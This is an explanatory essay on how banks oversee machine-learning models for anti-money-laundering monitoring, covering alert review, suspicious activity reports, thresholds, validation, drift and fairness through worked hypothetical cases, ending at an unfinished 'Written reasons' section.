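# Human and Compliance Oversight of Machine-Learning Models in Anti-Money Laundering

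## How banks monitor for money laundering and who reviews what

Money laundering is the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate money. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) cites an estimate by United Nations officials that it amounts to 2.1–4% of the world economy. International rules against it follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental standard-setter. They require banks to know who their customers are and how risky they are, and to watch for suspicious behaviour and report it. Banks use software to monitor payments because there are far too many for staff to read, but people are still needed because the software only flags activity that looks unusual. Machine-learning models make up a growing share of this software. Human and compliance oversight means the checks that people make on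 those models and their output.

### One payment, from monitoring to report

Suppose a café owner deposits €12,000 in cash into the café's account. The bank accepts the money, and that night it runs transaction monitoring, an automated search of customers' payments for signs of money laundering or terrorist financing. The deposit matches a rule that flags cash deposits above €10,000, an example given in the Dutch Banking Association's August 2026 white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*. The system then raises an alert, which is a customer or transaction that a rule or model has selected for examination.

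An analyst opens the alert and compares the deposit with what the bank knows about the café, including its business, its earlier deposits and perhaps press coverage of its owner. The analyst closes the alert if something explains the money, such as a festival weekend, and otherwise escalates the case with a recommendation. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual US bank examiners use (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act), describes a final decision-maker, either one person or a committee, with authority to decide whether the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR). In the European Union, the report must be sent by the compliance officer, the named person responsible for the bank's anti-money laundering programme (European Union, 2024).

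The report goes to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU). The European Union's *Article 19 Establishment of the FIU* (2024) requires each member state to have a single central FIU. The unit adds information from other sources and passes what it finds suspicious to law enforcement. The bank is not allowed to tell the café owner about any of this. Jensen and Iosifidis note that the bank generally hears little about what became of its report.

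US banks have 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. The FFIEC states that this period starts once a review has given the bank reason to suspect something, not when the software flags a payment. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is the job of the police. The FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to look mainly at whether the bank has a sound process for making it.

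The manual also asks banks to record why they did not file a suspicious activity report, but this advice is out of date. JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*, a legal commentary on newer guidance, reports that FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, sees no such requirement in the Bank Secrecy Act or its regulations. Dropping these records saves analysts work but makes it harder to check later whether they closed the right cases.

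Some cases reach the analyst without any software, such as when a cashier notices something suspicious or the police send an inquiry. These cases are among the few ways a bank can learn what the model missed.

### Rules, models and false alerts

A rule is an if-then statement that anyone can read, and compliance staff can tie it directly to the risk it is meant to catch. But most rules compare one kind of behaviour with one fixed number. The €10,000 rule flags the café's deposit even though the café banks a similar sum after every festival, and an inheritance or a house sale can trigger an alert in much the same way. Jensen and Iosifidis cite a figure that over 98% of alerts can be false. Because this figure comes from an earlier source and there is no single definition of a false alert, it is better read as a bad case than as an average.

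Changing the threshold does not help much. At €15,000 the rule no longer flags the café, but it also misses a launderer who deposits €12,000. Anyone who knows the limit can stay under it by splitting the cash into smaller deposits, which is called structuring or smurfing. The FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose filter flags only daily cash above $10,000 and therefore misses customers who structure. The bank can add a rule for deposits just under the limit, but many honest shopkeepers make those too.

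A machine-learning model weighs many facts at once. Jensen and Iosifidis write the task as estimating a probability,

$$F(x) = P(y = 1 \mid x)$$

where *x* is a list of features (measurable facts such as weekly cash deposits) and *y* equals 1 if the case ought to go to the authorities. The system raises an alert whenever $F(x) \geq \varepsilon$. An algorithm fits *F* to data. People choose ε, the alert threshold, and in choosing it they settle how much suspicious activity the bank is prepared to miss.

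Supervised learning fits the model to past cases with a recorded outcome, or label, such as "report filed", though the reliability of these labels is disputed. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. It groups customers who behave alike, or picks out those who behave unlike any others, so it can detect a scheme that the bank has never seen. It also produces more false alerts, because unusual behaviour is often innocent. Jensen and Iosifidis found some evidence that supervised methods perform better, but drew no firm conclusion because the literature is small, the studies use different kinds of data and many do not disclose their features. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, published in 2025 by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, recommends using rules, supervised methods and unsupervised methods together.

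Banks use trained models in two ways. A triage model scores the alerts that rules have already raised, so that the bank can rank them or, in some banks, close the lowest-scoring ones automatically. It never scores a customer who did not trigger a rule, so it misses anyone the rules miss. An alert-generating model scores every customer in its scope and raises alerts itself, so it can find people whom no rule would have caught. Its mistakes are harder to notice, though, because a customer who scores too low leaves no alert on file, while an alert that was wrongly closed in triage does stay on file.

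How much control people keep also depends on whether a bank builds one general model for all its laundering risks or a separate focus model for each. A general model picks up combinations of risks, such as structured cash followed by transfers to a high-risk country. Focus models let the bank set a separate threshold for each risk and rebuild a weak model without touching the rest, but they may miss these combinations and they leave the bank with many models to maintain. The Dutch Banking Association suggests that banks can run a general model as a base and put focus models beside it.

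### Precision and recall

Suppose a bank monitors 10,000 customers in a month and 50 of them deserve investigation. The system raises alerts on 400 customers, including 40 of those 50.

Suppose a monitoring system produces 400 alerts, 40 of which deserve investigation, out of 50 cases that do. Precision is the share of alerts that deserve investigation, here 10%. Recall is the share of deserving cases that the system catches, here 80%. If the bank raises the alert threshold and the system produces 100 alerts, 30 of them deserving, precision rises to 30% and recall falls to 60%. Analysts have a quarter as many alerts to review, but the bank misses ten more cases. The FFIEC warns banks against basing alert volume solely on their existing staff levels.

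(Plain accuracy, the share of all customers that the system gets right, is useless here. A system that never raised an alert would be right about 9,950 customers out of 10,000.)

The bank can measure precision because analysts read all 400 alerts, but it has to estimate recall because nobody has examined the other 9,600 customers. A real bank would not know the figure of 50 used in the example. Analysts can review a sample of cases that scored under the threshold, which is called below-the-line sampling, but missed cases are rare. In the first version of the example, a random sample of 500 customers without alerts would more likely than not include none of the ten that the system missed. Banks therefore often sample just under the threshold, where misses are more likely, and extrapolate. Recall also counts every missed case equally, whether it is a small tax dodge or a trafficking ring, so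 the Dutch Banking Association wants someone to assess how serious the misses are as well.

### The three lines

Banks divide responsibility for a control such as transaction monitoring into three lines. The first is the business and operations staff who run it, the second is the compliance and risk staff who challenge it, and the third is internal audit.

For monitoring models, the Wolfsberg Group further divides the second line into model risk management and assurance. Model risk management validates the model by testing its method, assumptions, data and thresholds independently of the people who built it. Assurance staff check whether the controls follow the bank's own policies. Audit then looks at governance, how staff handle and escalate alerts, and laundering methods that the whole arrangement might fail to cover. These reviews are worth doing only if they provide what the Federal Reserve's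 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls "effective challenge", which requires critics with expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation for their criticism to change something.

The Wolfsberg Group complains that these reviews overlap, that reviewers sometimes contradict each other, and that new models take months to launch when they could take weeks. It offers no figures, and its members would benefit from lighter review. Still, the delay is a problem because the bank keeps using its older controls until the new model launches.

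US regulators have recently loosened their formal expectations. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced guidance that replaces both the general model guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money laundering models. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the new guidance. It covers statistical triage models but excludes simple deterministic rules, such as the cash-deposit rule, as well as generative and agentic AI. The FFIEC manual calls for independent validation of automated monitoring systems, whether or not they are rule-based.

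### Who can step in, and when

The table combines the roles that the Dutch Banking Association, the FFIEC and the Wolfsberg Group describe. Banks divide these roles differently, and in a small bank one person may hold several. The last column is partly inference, because all three bodies write more about duties than about vetoes.

| Stage | Who can intervene | What they see | What they can stop or change |
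| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Risk and compliance staff | The bank's laundering risks, how each shows up in behaviour, which controls cover it | A plan that leaves a serious risk uncovered |
| Features and labels | Developers, analysts, compliance staff | Proposed inputs and the risks they relate to; past case outcomes | An input with no link to a risk, or one that stands in for a trait such as nationality |
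| Validation | Independent validators | Code, data, assumptions, tests on past cases | Approval of a model that fails its tests |
| Threshold setting | Model owner; compliance officer or senior management | Estimated precision and recall, expected number of alerts | A threshold that misses too much |
| Launch | Senior management, compliance staff, model owner | Results of the old and new systems against criteria agreed beforehand | The switch to the new model |
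| Alert review | Analyst | One alert, the main reasons for its score, the customer's file | That alert, by closing it; the analyst can also escalate it |
| Report decision | Compliance officer, other final decision-maker or committee | The analyst's findings and recommendation | The filing of that report |
| Monitoring | Model owner, developers, second line, audit | Precision, signs of drift, samples from below the threshold, analysts' feedback | Continued use of the model |
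| Retraining | Developers, validators, model owner | New labels; old and new versions side by side | Release of the new version; they can also demand a redesign |

The third column shows that the people who see individual customers are mostly not the people who see the model. The Dutch Banking Association's list of who needs which explanation follows the same split. Analysts get detailed reasons for individual scores, while compliance staff get an account of the model's general behaviour and the risks it does not cover.

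After the work in the last two rows, the bank returns to the earlier ones. Drift is a change in customer behaviour or data that makes a model less accurate over time. Banks watch for it with statistics that compare this month's data with the data the model was trained on. A jump in such a statistic is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate, because some changes are seasonal, such as different spending in December. If the model has become less accurate, developers retrain it on newer cases, and if that fails they redesign it. The Dutch Banking Association considers fully automatic retraining rarely practical because labels arrive late and a model can improve overall while it gets worse at detecting one particular risk.

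Human-in-the-loop means that a person must act before an individual model output takes effect, and it applies to the rows on alert review and the report decision. Compliance-in-the-loop, a working term used here, means that compliance staff take part in a model's design, approval, monitoring and change, and it applies to most of the other rows. A bank can have either without the other. For example, analysts might read every alert from a model that the compliance department never examined, or compliance staff might approve and monitor a triage model that closes thousands of alerts without anyone reading them.

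### Where the views part

Four views compete over where the human effort should go, though most banks mix them:

- Compliance staff should shape and approve the model, because its design settles which customers anyone will ever look at.
- An analyst should decide every alert, because it takes a person with the customer's file open to tell an odd payment from a suspicious one.
- A model should close the least suspicious alerts while people check samples of them, because every hour on a plainly false alert is an hour away from a serious case.
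- Named managers should answer for how well the whole system works, because a human signature on each case is poor evidence that the bank is catching launderers.

The disagreement is over five questions. Can reviewers see enough of how a model reached its result to correct it? Do banks give them the staff and authority to do so? Are analysts' decisions reliable enough to train and test models on? Which decisions must a person make by law? Does human sign-off still work as a check once software also carries out the investigation?

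## The case for compliance staff shaping and approving the model

The analyst who opened the café's alert could judge the café but could do nothing about customers whose scores stayed under the threshold, because they never appeared on the screen. In the example of 10,000 customers, the system missed ten who deserved investigation. Those misses resulted from earlier choices about which behaviour to turn into features, which past cases to train the model on, and where to set the alert threshold. People who hold this view want compliance staff involved in those choices, because most of the decisions that matter are made before an alert exists.

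Mistakes at this stage also let more laundering through. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert misses one customer, but if the design team gives the model no information about trade payments, it will miss everyone who launders through trade until somebody redesigns it.

There is also a legal argument for involving compliance staff. *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem* (Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven, 2025) points out that a reviewer can check ordinary software line by line against a legal duty. A trained model's behaviour comes from its data, so developers can only build in legal duties indirectly, through choices such as which fairness measure to use or how much personal data to include. The same law often allows several of these choices, so a developer who makes one is interpreting the law, even without legal advice.

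The Dutch Banking Association's August 2026 white paper gives the fullest account of the checks. It is industry advice, not a survey of what Dutch banks do, and it is much clearer about whom to consult than about who signs off on the model.

### From a list of risks to a list of features

Dutch law requires banks to identify and analyse their laundering risks, and banks record the results in a Systematic Integrity Risk Assessment. Staff first estimate inherent risk, meaning how likely each kind of laundering is at the bank and how much harm it would do without controls. They then work out how much of that risk the existing rules and models remove. If the remaining risk exceeds what the bank has decided to tolerate (its risk appetite), the bank needs another control. If it has no control at all for such a risk, the Dutch Banking Association counts this as a deficiency in the whole framework.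 In the United States, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule in April that would require banks to review the government's national laundering priorities and include them in their risk assessments where appropriate.

Next, staff write down how each risk would show up in payments or customer details. Structuring has only a few signs, such as repeated cash deposits by the same or related people within a short time. In VAT carousel fraud, traders pass goods in a circle across borders and one disappears with the tax it collected. This fraud has many signs, and none is enough alone. The list has to be complete because developers will build features only for the signs on it.

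The Dutch Banking Association wants developers to then turn the signs into features with the help of two groups of colleagues. Analysts explain which data they look at in an investigation and how they interpret it. Risk and compliance staff check that the features cover every risk on the list. For the café, an analyst might point out that a week's cash total means little unless it is compared with the same week of the previous year. A developer who had planned to use only the weekly total would then add that comparison.

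Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, show what such a match between features and laundering patterns looks like. They designed a monitoring system for Rwanda and tested it on synthetic payments. Totals over the past hour, day and week are there to catch structuring, and the balance between money in and money out is there to catch accounts that only pass money along. To measure how far an account spreads its payments, they use

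$$H = \sum_{c} p(c)^2$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of the account's activity that involves counterparty *c*. An account with a single counterparty scores 1, and an account that deals equally with ten scores 0.1. If a wallet drops from 1 to 0.1 overnight, its owner may be sending money to a ring of mules (people who move criminal money through their own accounts). Or the owner may have hired nine more people and started paying wages. A compliance officer can follow that much without any statistics, and can ask what else in the model would tell the two apart.

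After this, developers drop the features that add nothing. The Dutch Banking Association strongly recommends this because a smaller model uses less personal data and is less likely to learn coincidences. But it also warns that a feature for rare behaviour may add very few alerts overall but still be decisive in an individual case. Ranking features by their overall contribution tends to remove such features, so compliance staff should review the discarded features as well as the final list.

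### Coverage of each risk

If the system uses several focus models instead of one general model, compliance staff can send one back without holding up the others. They have to approve a general model as a whole, and a good overall result can hide its failure to detect one type of crime. Of the 50 customers who deserved investigation, 42 might have been structuring cash and eight might have been moving the proceeds of human trafficking. The system could reach its 80% recall by catching 40 of the cash cases and none of the trafficking cases.

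To find gaps like this, the Dutch Banking Association suggests counting features, alerts and suspicious activity reports separately for each risk. Developers can count features from a list, but to count alerts they need a technique such as Shapley values, which divides a score among the inputs that produced it. In the white paper's example, an alert scores 0.97, and three months of cash deposits account for 80% of that score, round amounts for 15% and cash withdrawals for 3%. Developers can assign each feature to its risk and add up these shares over all alerts to get a rough number of alerts per risk. Doing the same for only the alerts that led to a report gives a rough number of reports per risk.

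A low number may only mean that the risk is rare at this bank. In that case the feature count at least shows whether the model could detect it. A high number is reassuring only if the developers matched features to risks correctly, which is a matter of judgement. The calculation does not work for missed cases, because their scores are too low for the breakdown to mean anything, so analysts have to assign those cases to a risk by hand. The Dutch Banking Association then wants the bank to check that no single risk makes up an outsized share of the misses.

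### Fairness, and other laws that apply at the same time

Laundering schemes often cross borders, so a model that gives foreign payments heavy weight will raise more alerts on customers with family or business abroad. The Dutch Banking Association wants a fairness assessment before the model's output can affect anyone. If 1,000 of a bank's 10,000 customers were born abroad and they receive 100 of the 400 alerts, they get alerts at three times the rate of everyone else. Alert volume parity measures this gap, while false positive rate parity compares how often innocent customers in each group get an alert.

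A bank may be unable to satisfy every fairness measure at once, so people have to choose among them. The Dutch Banking Association wants the business, legal and privacy staff and the model's owner to agree on the choice and justify it. If a fairness assessment finds a serious problem, developers can remove features that stand in for a protected trait, give some groups more weight in training, or set different thresholds for different groups. A developer should not decide alone to set different thresholds, because the bank would then investigate some customers and not others with the same score.

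Fairness is also only one of the laws that apply, and satisfying one can make it harder to satisfy another. Hanson and colleagues propose a procedure in five stages:

1. Lawyers list the legal duties and take a reasoned position on what each one means.
2. Lawyers and data scientists translate each duty into one or more technical options, and choose a way to gauge how well a model meets it.
3. Data scientists combine the options and train a model on each workable combination.
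4. The team compares the models on every gauge.
5. The team picks one and writes down the legal justification.

Hanson and colleagues try this out in what they call a toy case study of an imaginary bank that sorts transactions into suspicious and unsuspicious ones. The bank's legal team arrives at five requirements. The model must use no more personal data than it needs, must not discriminate by gender, must not itself count as personal data, must be explainable, and must cover laundering at least as well as before. Combining the options for meeting these requirements gives eight models. Hanson and colleagues did not train them but filled in possible results based on earlier research, so the numbers illustrate the procedure and are not evidence about real banks. Three of the eight models are enough to show the trade-offs.

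| Model | Recall | Precision | Gender disparity | Data used | Personal details blurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 84% | No |
| Set 3 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 70% | Yes |
| Set 7 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 72% | Yes |

Gender disparity here means the difference in how the model treats men and women with similar assets and sources of wealth. Blurring means making personal details vaguer until each record looks the same as at least six others.

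The imaginary team picks Set 3. It has one point less recall than Set 1 but protects personal data better, which seems a reasonable trade-off. Set 7 adds a step to Set 3 that decides borderline cases so as to narrow the gap between the genders. This reduces disparity from 0.11 to 0.03, but the bank would miss another 40 of every 1,000 laundering transactions. The team accepts the disparity in Set 3 because some disparity is to be expected and part of it probably has causes that the data do not capture. In its written justification, the team compares Set 3 with Sets 1, 2 and 5 but does not mention Set 7. This omission is unfortunate because Set 7 is the option a court would be most likely to ask about in a discrimination case.

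### Validation and effective challenge

Once a model is built, independent validators have to test it. The 2011 guidance on how US banks should do this, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, ceased to apply on 17 April 2026, along with the 2021 statement on anti-money laundering models. Regulators did not replace the statement with anything specific to money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions laundering only in the title of the statement it supersedes.

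The new text keeps much of the 2011 approach, including its three core elements of validation, as listed by the consultancy Protiviti (2026): conceptual soundness (whether the design makes sense), outcomes analysis (whether the results match what happened) and ongoing monitoring. It also keeps "effective challenge", and the demanding part of this is that critics must be able to get the model changed. Even an excellent validation report on a missing risk isn't effective challenge if the model launches unchanged.

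The new guidance has a narrower scope than the 2011 guidance. According to a comparison by another consultancy, Management Solutions, the 2011 guidance did not expressly exclude rule-based processes and set no minimum size of bank. The new guidance excludes simple rules and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also gives no role to a bank's board or senior management, and only recommends that banks define who is responsible for each key activity. However, the Federal Reserve generally considers models riskier if they help a bank meet regulatory requirements. Anti-money laundering models do this, so they should get a more thorough review.

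This was still the position in November 2026. The OCC's (2026) framework for bank examiners covers generative and agentic AI and notes that the OCC's April guidance covers other models. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* dates the framework to 4 November and states that it creates no new requirements.

Banks would be unwise to ignore the April guidance, even though it is not binding. The Federal Reserve notes that supervisors can still act when poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 news report based on unnamed sources, describes examiners relying on existing frameworks, such as model risk management, when they ask banks to map their use of AI in customer checks and sanctions screening.

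Much of a validator's work on a laundering model is checking whether the test results overstate its performance. Developers hold back part of the data to test the model on. The Dutch Banking Association warns that all of a customer's transactions must go into the same part. Otherwise the model might be trained on the café's January deposits, tested on its February deposits, and score well because it has learned patterns specific to that café.

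Validators also have to know which summary figure to look at. Developers often use AUROC, which can look impressive when launderers are rare because ranking thousands of innocent customers correctly raises the score. The Dutch Banking Association prefers the area under the precision–recall curve. One of the models that Nahimana and Gaba tested scored 0.047 on that measure. A perfect model would score 1, but random guessing would have scored only about 0.001, because about one transaction in a thousand in their data was laundering.

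### Approving the threshold

The same experiment shows how much depends on the threshold. Nahimana and Gaba set it so that about 90% of alerts would be correct. Among 1.43 million test transactions, the model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. At a rate of one laundering transaction per thousand, the test data would have contained about 1,400, so the model caught fewer than 5% of them. A manager who looked only at precision would have approved a model that missed more than 95% of the laundering transactions.

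Nahimana and Gaba then combined several models. Alerts fell from 72 to 65 and correct alerts from 64 to 59, so analysts would have seven fewer alerts to read, but the bank would miss five more real cases. They describe both changes as small. The payments are synthetic, so we can infer little about a real bank from these results, but a compliance officer should ask for the same comparison before approving a real threshold.

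The Dutch Banking Association's white paper advises banks to set a model's threshold by weighing missed cases, needless investigations, supervisors' expectations and the investigation team's capacity, and to document their reasons. A bank with enough reliable labels can set a target such as 95% recall. But the white paper does not specify who must sign off on the threshold or the launch, which looks like a gap. If the developer proposes a threshold and the head of operations accepts it, compliance staff may only find out afterwards how much laundering the bank has agreed to miss. The case for compliance approval implies that the compliance officer should sign off, based on estimated misses for each risk.

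The Dutch Banking Association also accepts that some thresholds may move automatically as payment patterns or staff availability change. The compliance officer would have to approve the formula for moving these thresholds and the limits within which they can move.

### Launch and the parallel run

In a hypothetical example, the old rules produce 400 alerts and 40 suspicious activity reports (SARs). The new model produces 250 alerts and 46 SARs, but misses five of the 40 cases that the rules found. Some people would refuse to launch it under the principle of "no SAR left behind", which requires a new system to catch everything the old one caught. The Dutch Banking Association calls this standard unrealistic and asks instead for a net improvement, such as more reports in total or fewer false alerts.

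The net standard is better because the 40 old reports cover only the cases the old rules could find, and a test that counts only losses ignores the 11 cases the model added. Someone still has to read the five lost cases, though. If all five involve the same kind of laundering, the model has a gap in its coverage that the better total does not justify.

The Dutch Banking Association's position on parallel runs is harder to assess. In a parallel run, a bank operates the old and new systems side by side for some months and compares their alerts, which is slow and creates a lot of extra work for analysts. The association does not think banks should have to do this by default. It thinks everyone involved should agree in advance on the evidence and criteria, and the model should then meet them. The evidence can come from past cases and from samples above and below the threshold.

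This argument is convincing for a triage model, because analysts have already decided every past alert that the model would have closed. The bank can test the model on last year's alerts without waiting, as long as those decisions were sound. An alert-generating model, however, picks out customers whom nobody has examined. The bank has no outcomes for them, so analysts have to investigate at least a sample anyway. A short parallel run with a fixed end date is one way to do this. The Dutch Banking Association represents the banks that pay for parallel runs. A bank can limit the danger by replacing the rules for one risk at a time, which the white paper allows.

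### Drift and retraining

After launch, somebody has to notice when the model goes stale. The Dutch Banking Association recommends a monitoring plan that names the people responsible, fixes the dates and measures, and schedules feedback from analysts. For changes in the data, one of the most common measures is the population stability index. Developers divide customers into bins and calculate

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

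where $e_i$ is the share of customers in bin *i* in the training data and $a_i$ is the share now. If nothing has changed, the index is zero.

Take two bins, customers who deposit little cash and customers who deposit a lot. In the training data they were 90% and 10% of customers, and this month they are 80% and 20%. Then

$$\mathrm{PSI} = (0.8-0.9)\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + (0.2-0.1)\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.012 + 0.069 = 0.081$$

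The bank compares the result with a limit that it has set for itself. If the limit is 0.05, this month breaches it.

The breach shows that customers are using more cash, but not why, or whether the model now scores them less accurately. A festival season or a fault in the data feed could produce an index of 0.081. The index would also be 0.081 if the share of heavy cash users had fallen from 20% to 10%, because the formula gives the same result in both directions. So developers have to investigate each breach by hand.

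A low index is just as inconclusive, because launderers are so few that they barely affect it. If 50 launderers among 10,000 customers all switched from using little cash to using a lot, and nobody else changed, the second bin would grow from 10% to 10.5% and the index would be about 0.0003, which is below any sensible limit. So the bank also has to watch the precision of recent alerts and check samples from below the threshold.

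The Dutch Banking Association advises retraining the model on recent data on a schedule, for example once a year, even when nothing seems wrong. Nahimana and Gaba would expect banks to do this often, because they see drift as continuous. In Rwanda, farming cycles, remittance seasons and public holidays all change how people pay, and launderers adapt too. Nahimana and Gaba want banks to recalibrate on a schedule that supervisors can audit. If an investigation uncovers a new laundering method, retraining will not help if the model has no feature for it. The bank has to add the method to the risk assessment first, and then return to the feature work.

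### Skill, paperwork and delay

Neither the Dutch Banking Association nor the US regulators give figures on how often compliance staff have changed a model, or on whether the changed models caught more launderers. The case for involving compliance staff rests on argument rather than data, and there are three serious objections to it.

One objection is that compliance staff may lack the technical skill to challenge a developer. Hanson and colleagues answer this with a division of labour in which data scientists explain what each measure does and does not capture, and lawyers decide what follows from it. The Dutch Banking Association similarly gives compliance staff an analysis of coverage and leaves the code to validators. This works for many of the best questions, such as why a model has no feature for trade payments, because asking them requires no statistics.

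Approval by compliance staff works less well when they have to trust someone else's description of the model. In the toy case study, for example, the written justification calls Set 3 a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but the list of combinations calls it a logistic regression, which is closer to a weighted sum. The case study is also inconsistent about which of the two is more explainable. These are slips in a made-up example, but a lawyer who read only the justification would have approved the wrong kind of model, so at least one person has to be able to read both documents. Even that may not be enough for a vendor's model. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the bank may never receive the code, data or method, but still expects somebody to validate the product.

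The second objection is that approval turns into paperwork. Every step above produces a document, and a bank could complete them all for a bad model. US officials share this concern. FinCEN (2026) says its proposed rule would move banks away from a "check-the-box" exercise. FinCEN would also separate flaws in the design of a bank's programme from failures in running it, so good design documents would be no defence for a bank that let its monitoring lapse.

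A bank can check whether compliance approval is only paperwork by looking at what the reviewers have changed. If compliance staff have approved twenty models in a row without getting a feature added, a threshold moved or a launch postponed, either the developers are exceptionally good or nobody is really challenging them. Most banks could check this in their own records.

The last objection is delay, and it may be the strongest. The Wolfsberg Group's complaint about slow launches is persuasive because launderers benefit every month that a bank keeps using the worse model. Some of the delay is avoidable. If everyone agrees on the criteria before the tests begin, nobody can ask for another three months of data at the end. A scheduled refresh with the same features needs less scrutiny than a new design, although someone should still check that the model covers each risk.

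The Federal Reserve also accepts that a bank may sometimes use a model before validation is complete, for example when the business need is urgent. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and either restrict its use or monitor it more closely. For an anti-money-laundering model, one sensible restriction would be to let it add alerts to those from the old rules but not close any. A bad model would then waste analysts' time, but it could not hide a customer the rules had flagged.

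## The case for an analyst deciding every alert

Some people would make that restriction permanent, however well a model did in validation. They would let a model add alerts to the queue, but they want people to close every alert and decide whether the bank reports a customer to the financial intelligence unit. The arguments for a person approving every report are stronger than those for a person closing every alert.

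### One alert from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a driving instructor usually deposits about €400 in cash a month. In March she makes five cash deposits totalling €47,000 within two weeks: €9,800, €9,600, €9,500, €9,200 and €8,900. None falls under the rule on deposits above €10,000, but a model gives her a high score and the system raises an alert.

A first analyst opens the alert. Software vendors call this Level 1 review and the senior analyst's later work Level 2, as in Sanction Scanner's *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*. The screen shows the score and the main reasons for it. The Dutch Banking Association notes that some banks group related features so that the analyst reads "abnormal cash patterns" instead of a standard deviation. The FFIEC expects banks to also give analysts the account records, the customer's file and outside sources such as press searches and subscription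 databases. Here, the file describes a self-employed instructor with no earlier alerts, and the press search finds nothing. At €60 a lesson, she would have had to teach almost 800 lessons for cash. Amounts just under €10,000 also look like structuring, so the analyst escalates the case.

A senior analyst contacts her. The analyst may ask where the money came from, but must not reveal whether the bank has reported her. She answers that her father died in January and had kept his savings at home, and that she split the money because the deposit machine at her branch takes only a limited number of notes per visit. She sends the notary's inventory of the estate, which lists €47,500 in cash, and the branch confirms the machine's limit. The senior analyst closes the alert and writes down why.

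If the inventory had listed only €12,000, €35,000 would be unexplained, and the senior analyst would send the case to the compliance officer with a recommendation to report it. The officer would probably agree, because according to the Dutch Banking Association, banks must report when they cannot reasonably exclude laundering. The customer's payments are the same in both versions, so a model that uses only payment data would give her the same score.

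If a committee rather than one officer decides whether to file a suspicious activity report, the FFIEC wants a clear process for settling disagreements. Someone then writes the report's narrative, the only part of the US form that summarises what looked suspicious. A disorganised narrative can make the report very hard for investigators to use, even when the decision to file was right.

A case may not end when the bank files a suspicious activity report. In joint guidance with the US banking agencies, FinCEN (2025) explained that a bank need not carry out a separate review after filing to see whether the activity has continued. Many banks had treated a suggestion from 2000 to do this as a duty. The FFIEC still wants banks to have criteria for closing an account after repeated reports. The police may ask the bank in writing to keep such an account open, but the bank decides whether to do so.

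Experienced analysts re-examine a sample of decided alerts. The Dutch Banking Association recommends this partly because the bank will use the analysts' decisions to measure and retrain the model.

### What the analysts could not change

Both analysts could close the alert, pass it on or ask for more information, but neither could lower the score, move the threshold or alter the model. The FFIEC says banks should restrict access to monitoring systems, and that the compliance officer or senior management should generally approve changes. This is sensible, because an analyst with sixty alerts waiting could otherwise shorten the queue by raising the threshold.

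But it also means that the senior analyst, who now knows about the deposit machine, cannot stop the model from flagging the next customer who splits a deposit because of it, and can only tell the people who run the model. The scheduled feedback in the Dutch Banking Association's monitoring plan is meant to cover such results, which make no sense to the model's users. Until the developers act on that feedback, analysts will keep closing these alerts one at a time.

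### Suspicion depends on context

Supporters of human review start from what makes a payment suspicious. Under the US rules that the FFIEC sets out, one ground for a report is that the bank has looked into a payment that is unusual for the customer and found no good reason for it. Somebody therefore has to look for an explanation before the bank can report a payment on this ground.

Identifying structuring depends even more on context, because the law defines it by purpose. FinCEN's 2025 guidance states that deposits at or near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer arranged them to avoid the separate report that US banks file on cash above that amount. The instructor arranged her deposits to suit a machine, not to avoid that report.

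In the notation used earlier, the model estimates $P(y = 1 \mid x)$, where *x* is the list of features. Suppose that four in ten customers with her pattern of deposits deserve a report. Even a perfect model can then only give all ten a score of 0.4, because their features are identical. The analysts add further information *z*, here the inventory and the branch's answer, and estimate

$$P(y = 1 \mid x, z)$$

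which may be close to 0 for one of these customers and close to 1 for another.

A sceptic can reply that the bank should move more of *z* into *x*, as banks already do to some extent. The Dutch Banking Association mentions press reports and customer risk ratings as possible inputs, so a model can take over part of the analyst's research. But the bank did not have the notary's inventory until an analyst asked, and the analyst asked only because of the alert. Banks could let software ask the question too, though someone would still have to judge whether the answer explains the money.

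This is a good argument for investigating before filing a report. It gives less support to reading every alert, because the benefit of doing so depends on how often the extra information changes the decision. If analysts examined 1,000 low-scoring alerts and found an innocent explanation for every one, they would have learned nothing they could not have inferred from the scores. Supporters would need to show that a fair number of low-scoring alerts look more suspicious after an analyst has read the file.

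### Harm to innocent customers

A report on the instructor would go into a database that US tax investigators searched more than 3.9 million times in fiscal year 2025, according to the IRS (2026). The bank could not tell her about the report, so she could not correct it. US law also protects the bank from civil liability for filing it. The review before filing may therefore be the last time anyone asks for her explanation. If the bank files several reports on her, she may also lose the account.

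The number of searches shows that investigators use these reports, but it does not measure how often a report harms an innocent person. Still, limited evidence is enough to justify a careful review before a step that the customer cannot contest.

The same argument does not support human review of alerts that the bank would close anyway. If a model wrongly closes an alert, the victims of the crime may suffer, but the customer does not. Human review can even burden innocent customers, because it leads analysts to ask them about their money. The Dutch Banking Association lists unnecessary contact with customers as a known fairness risk.

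### Written reasons

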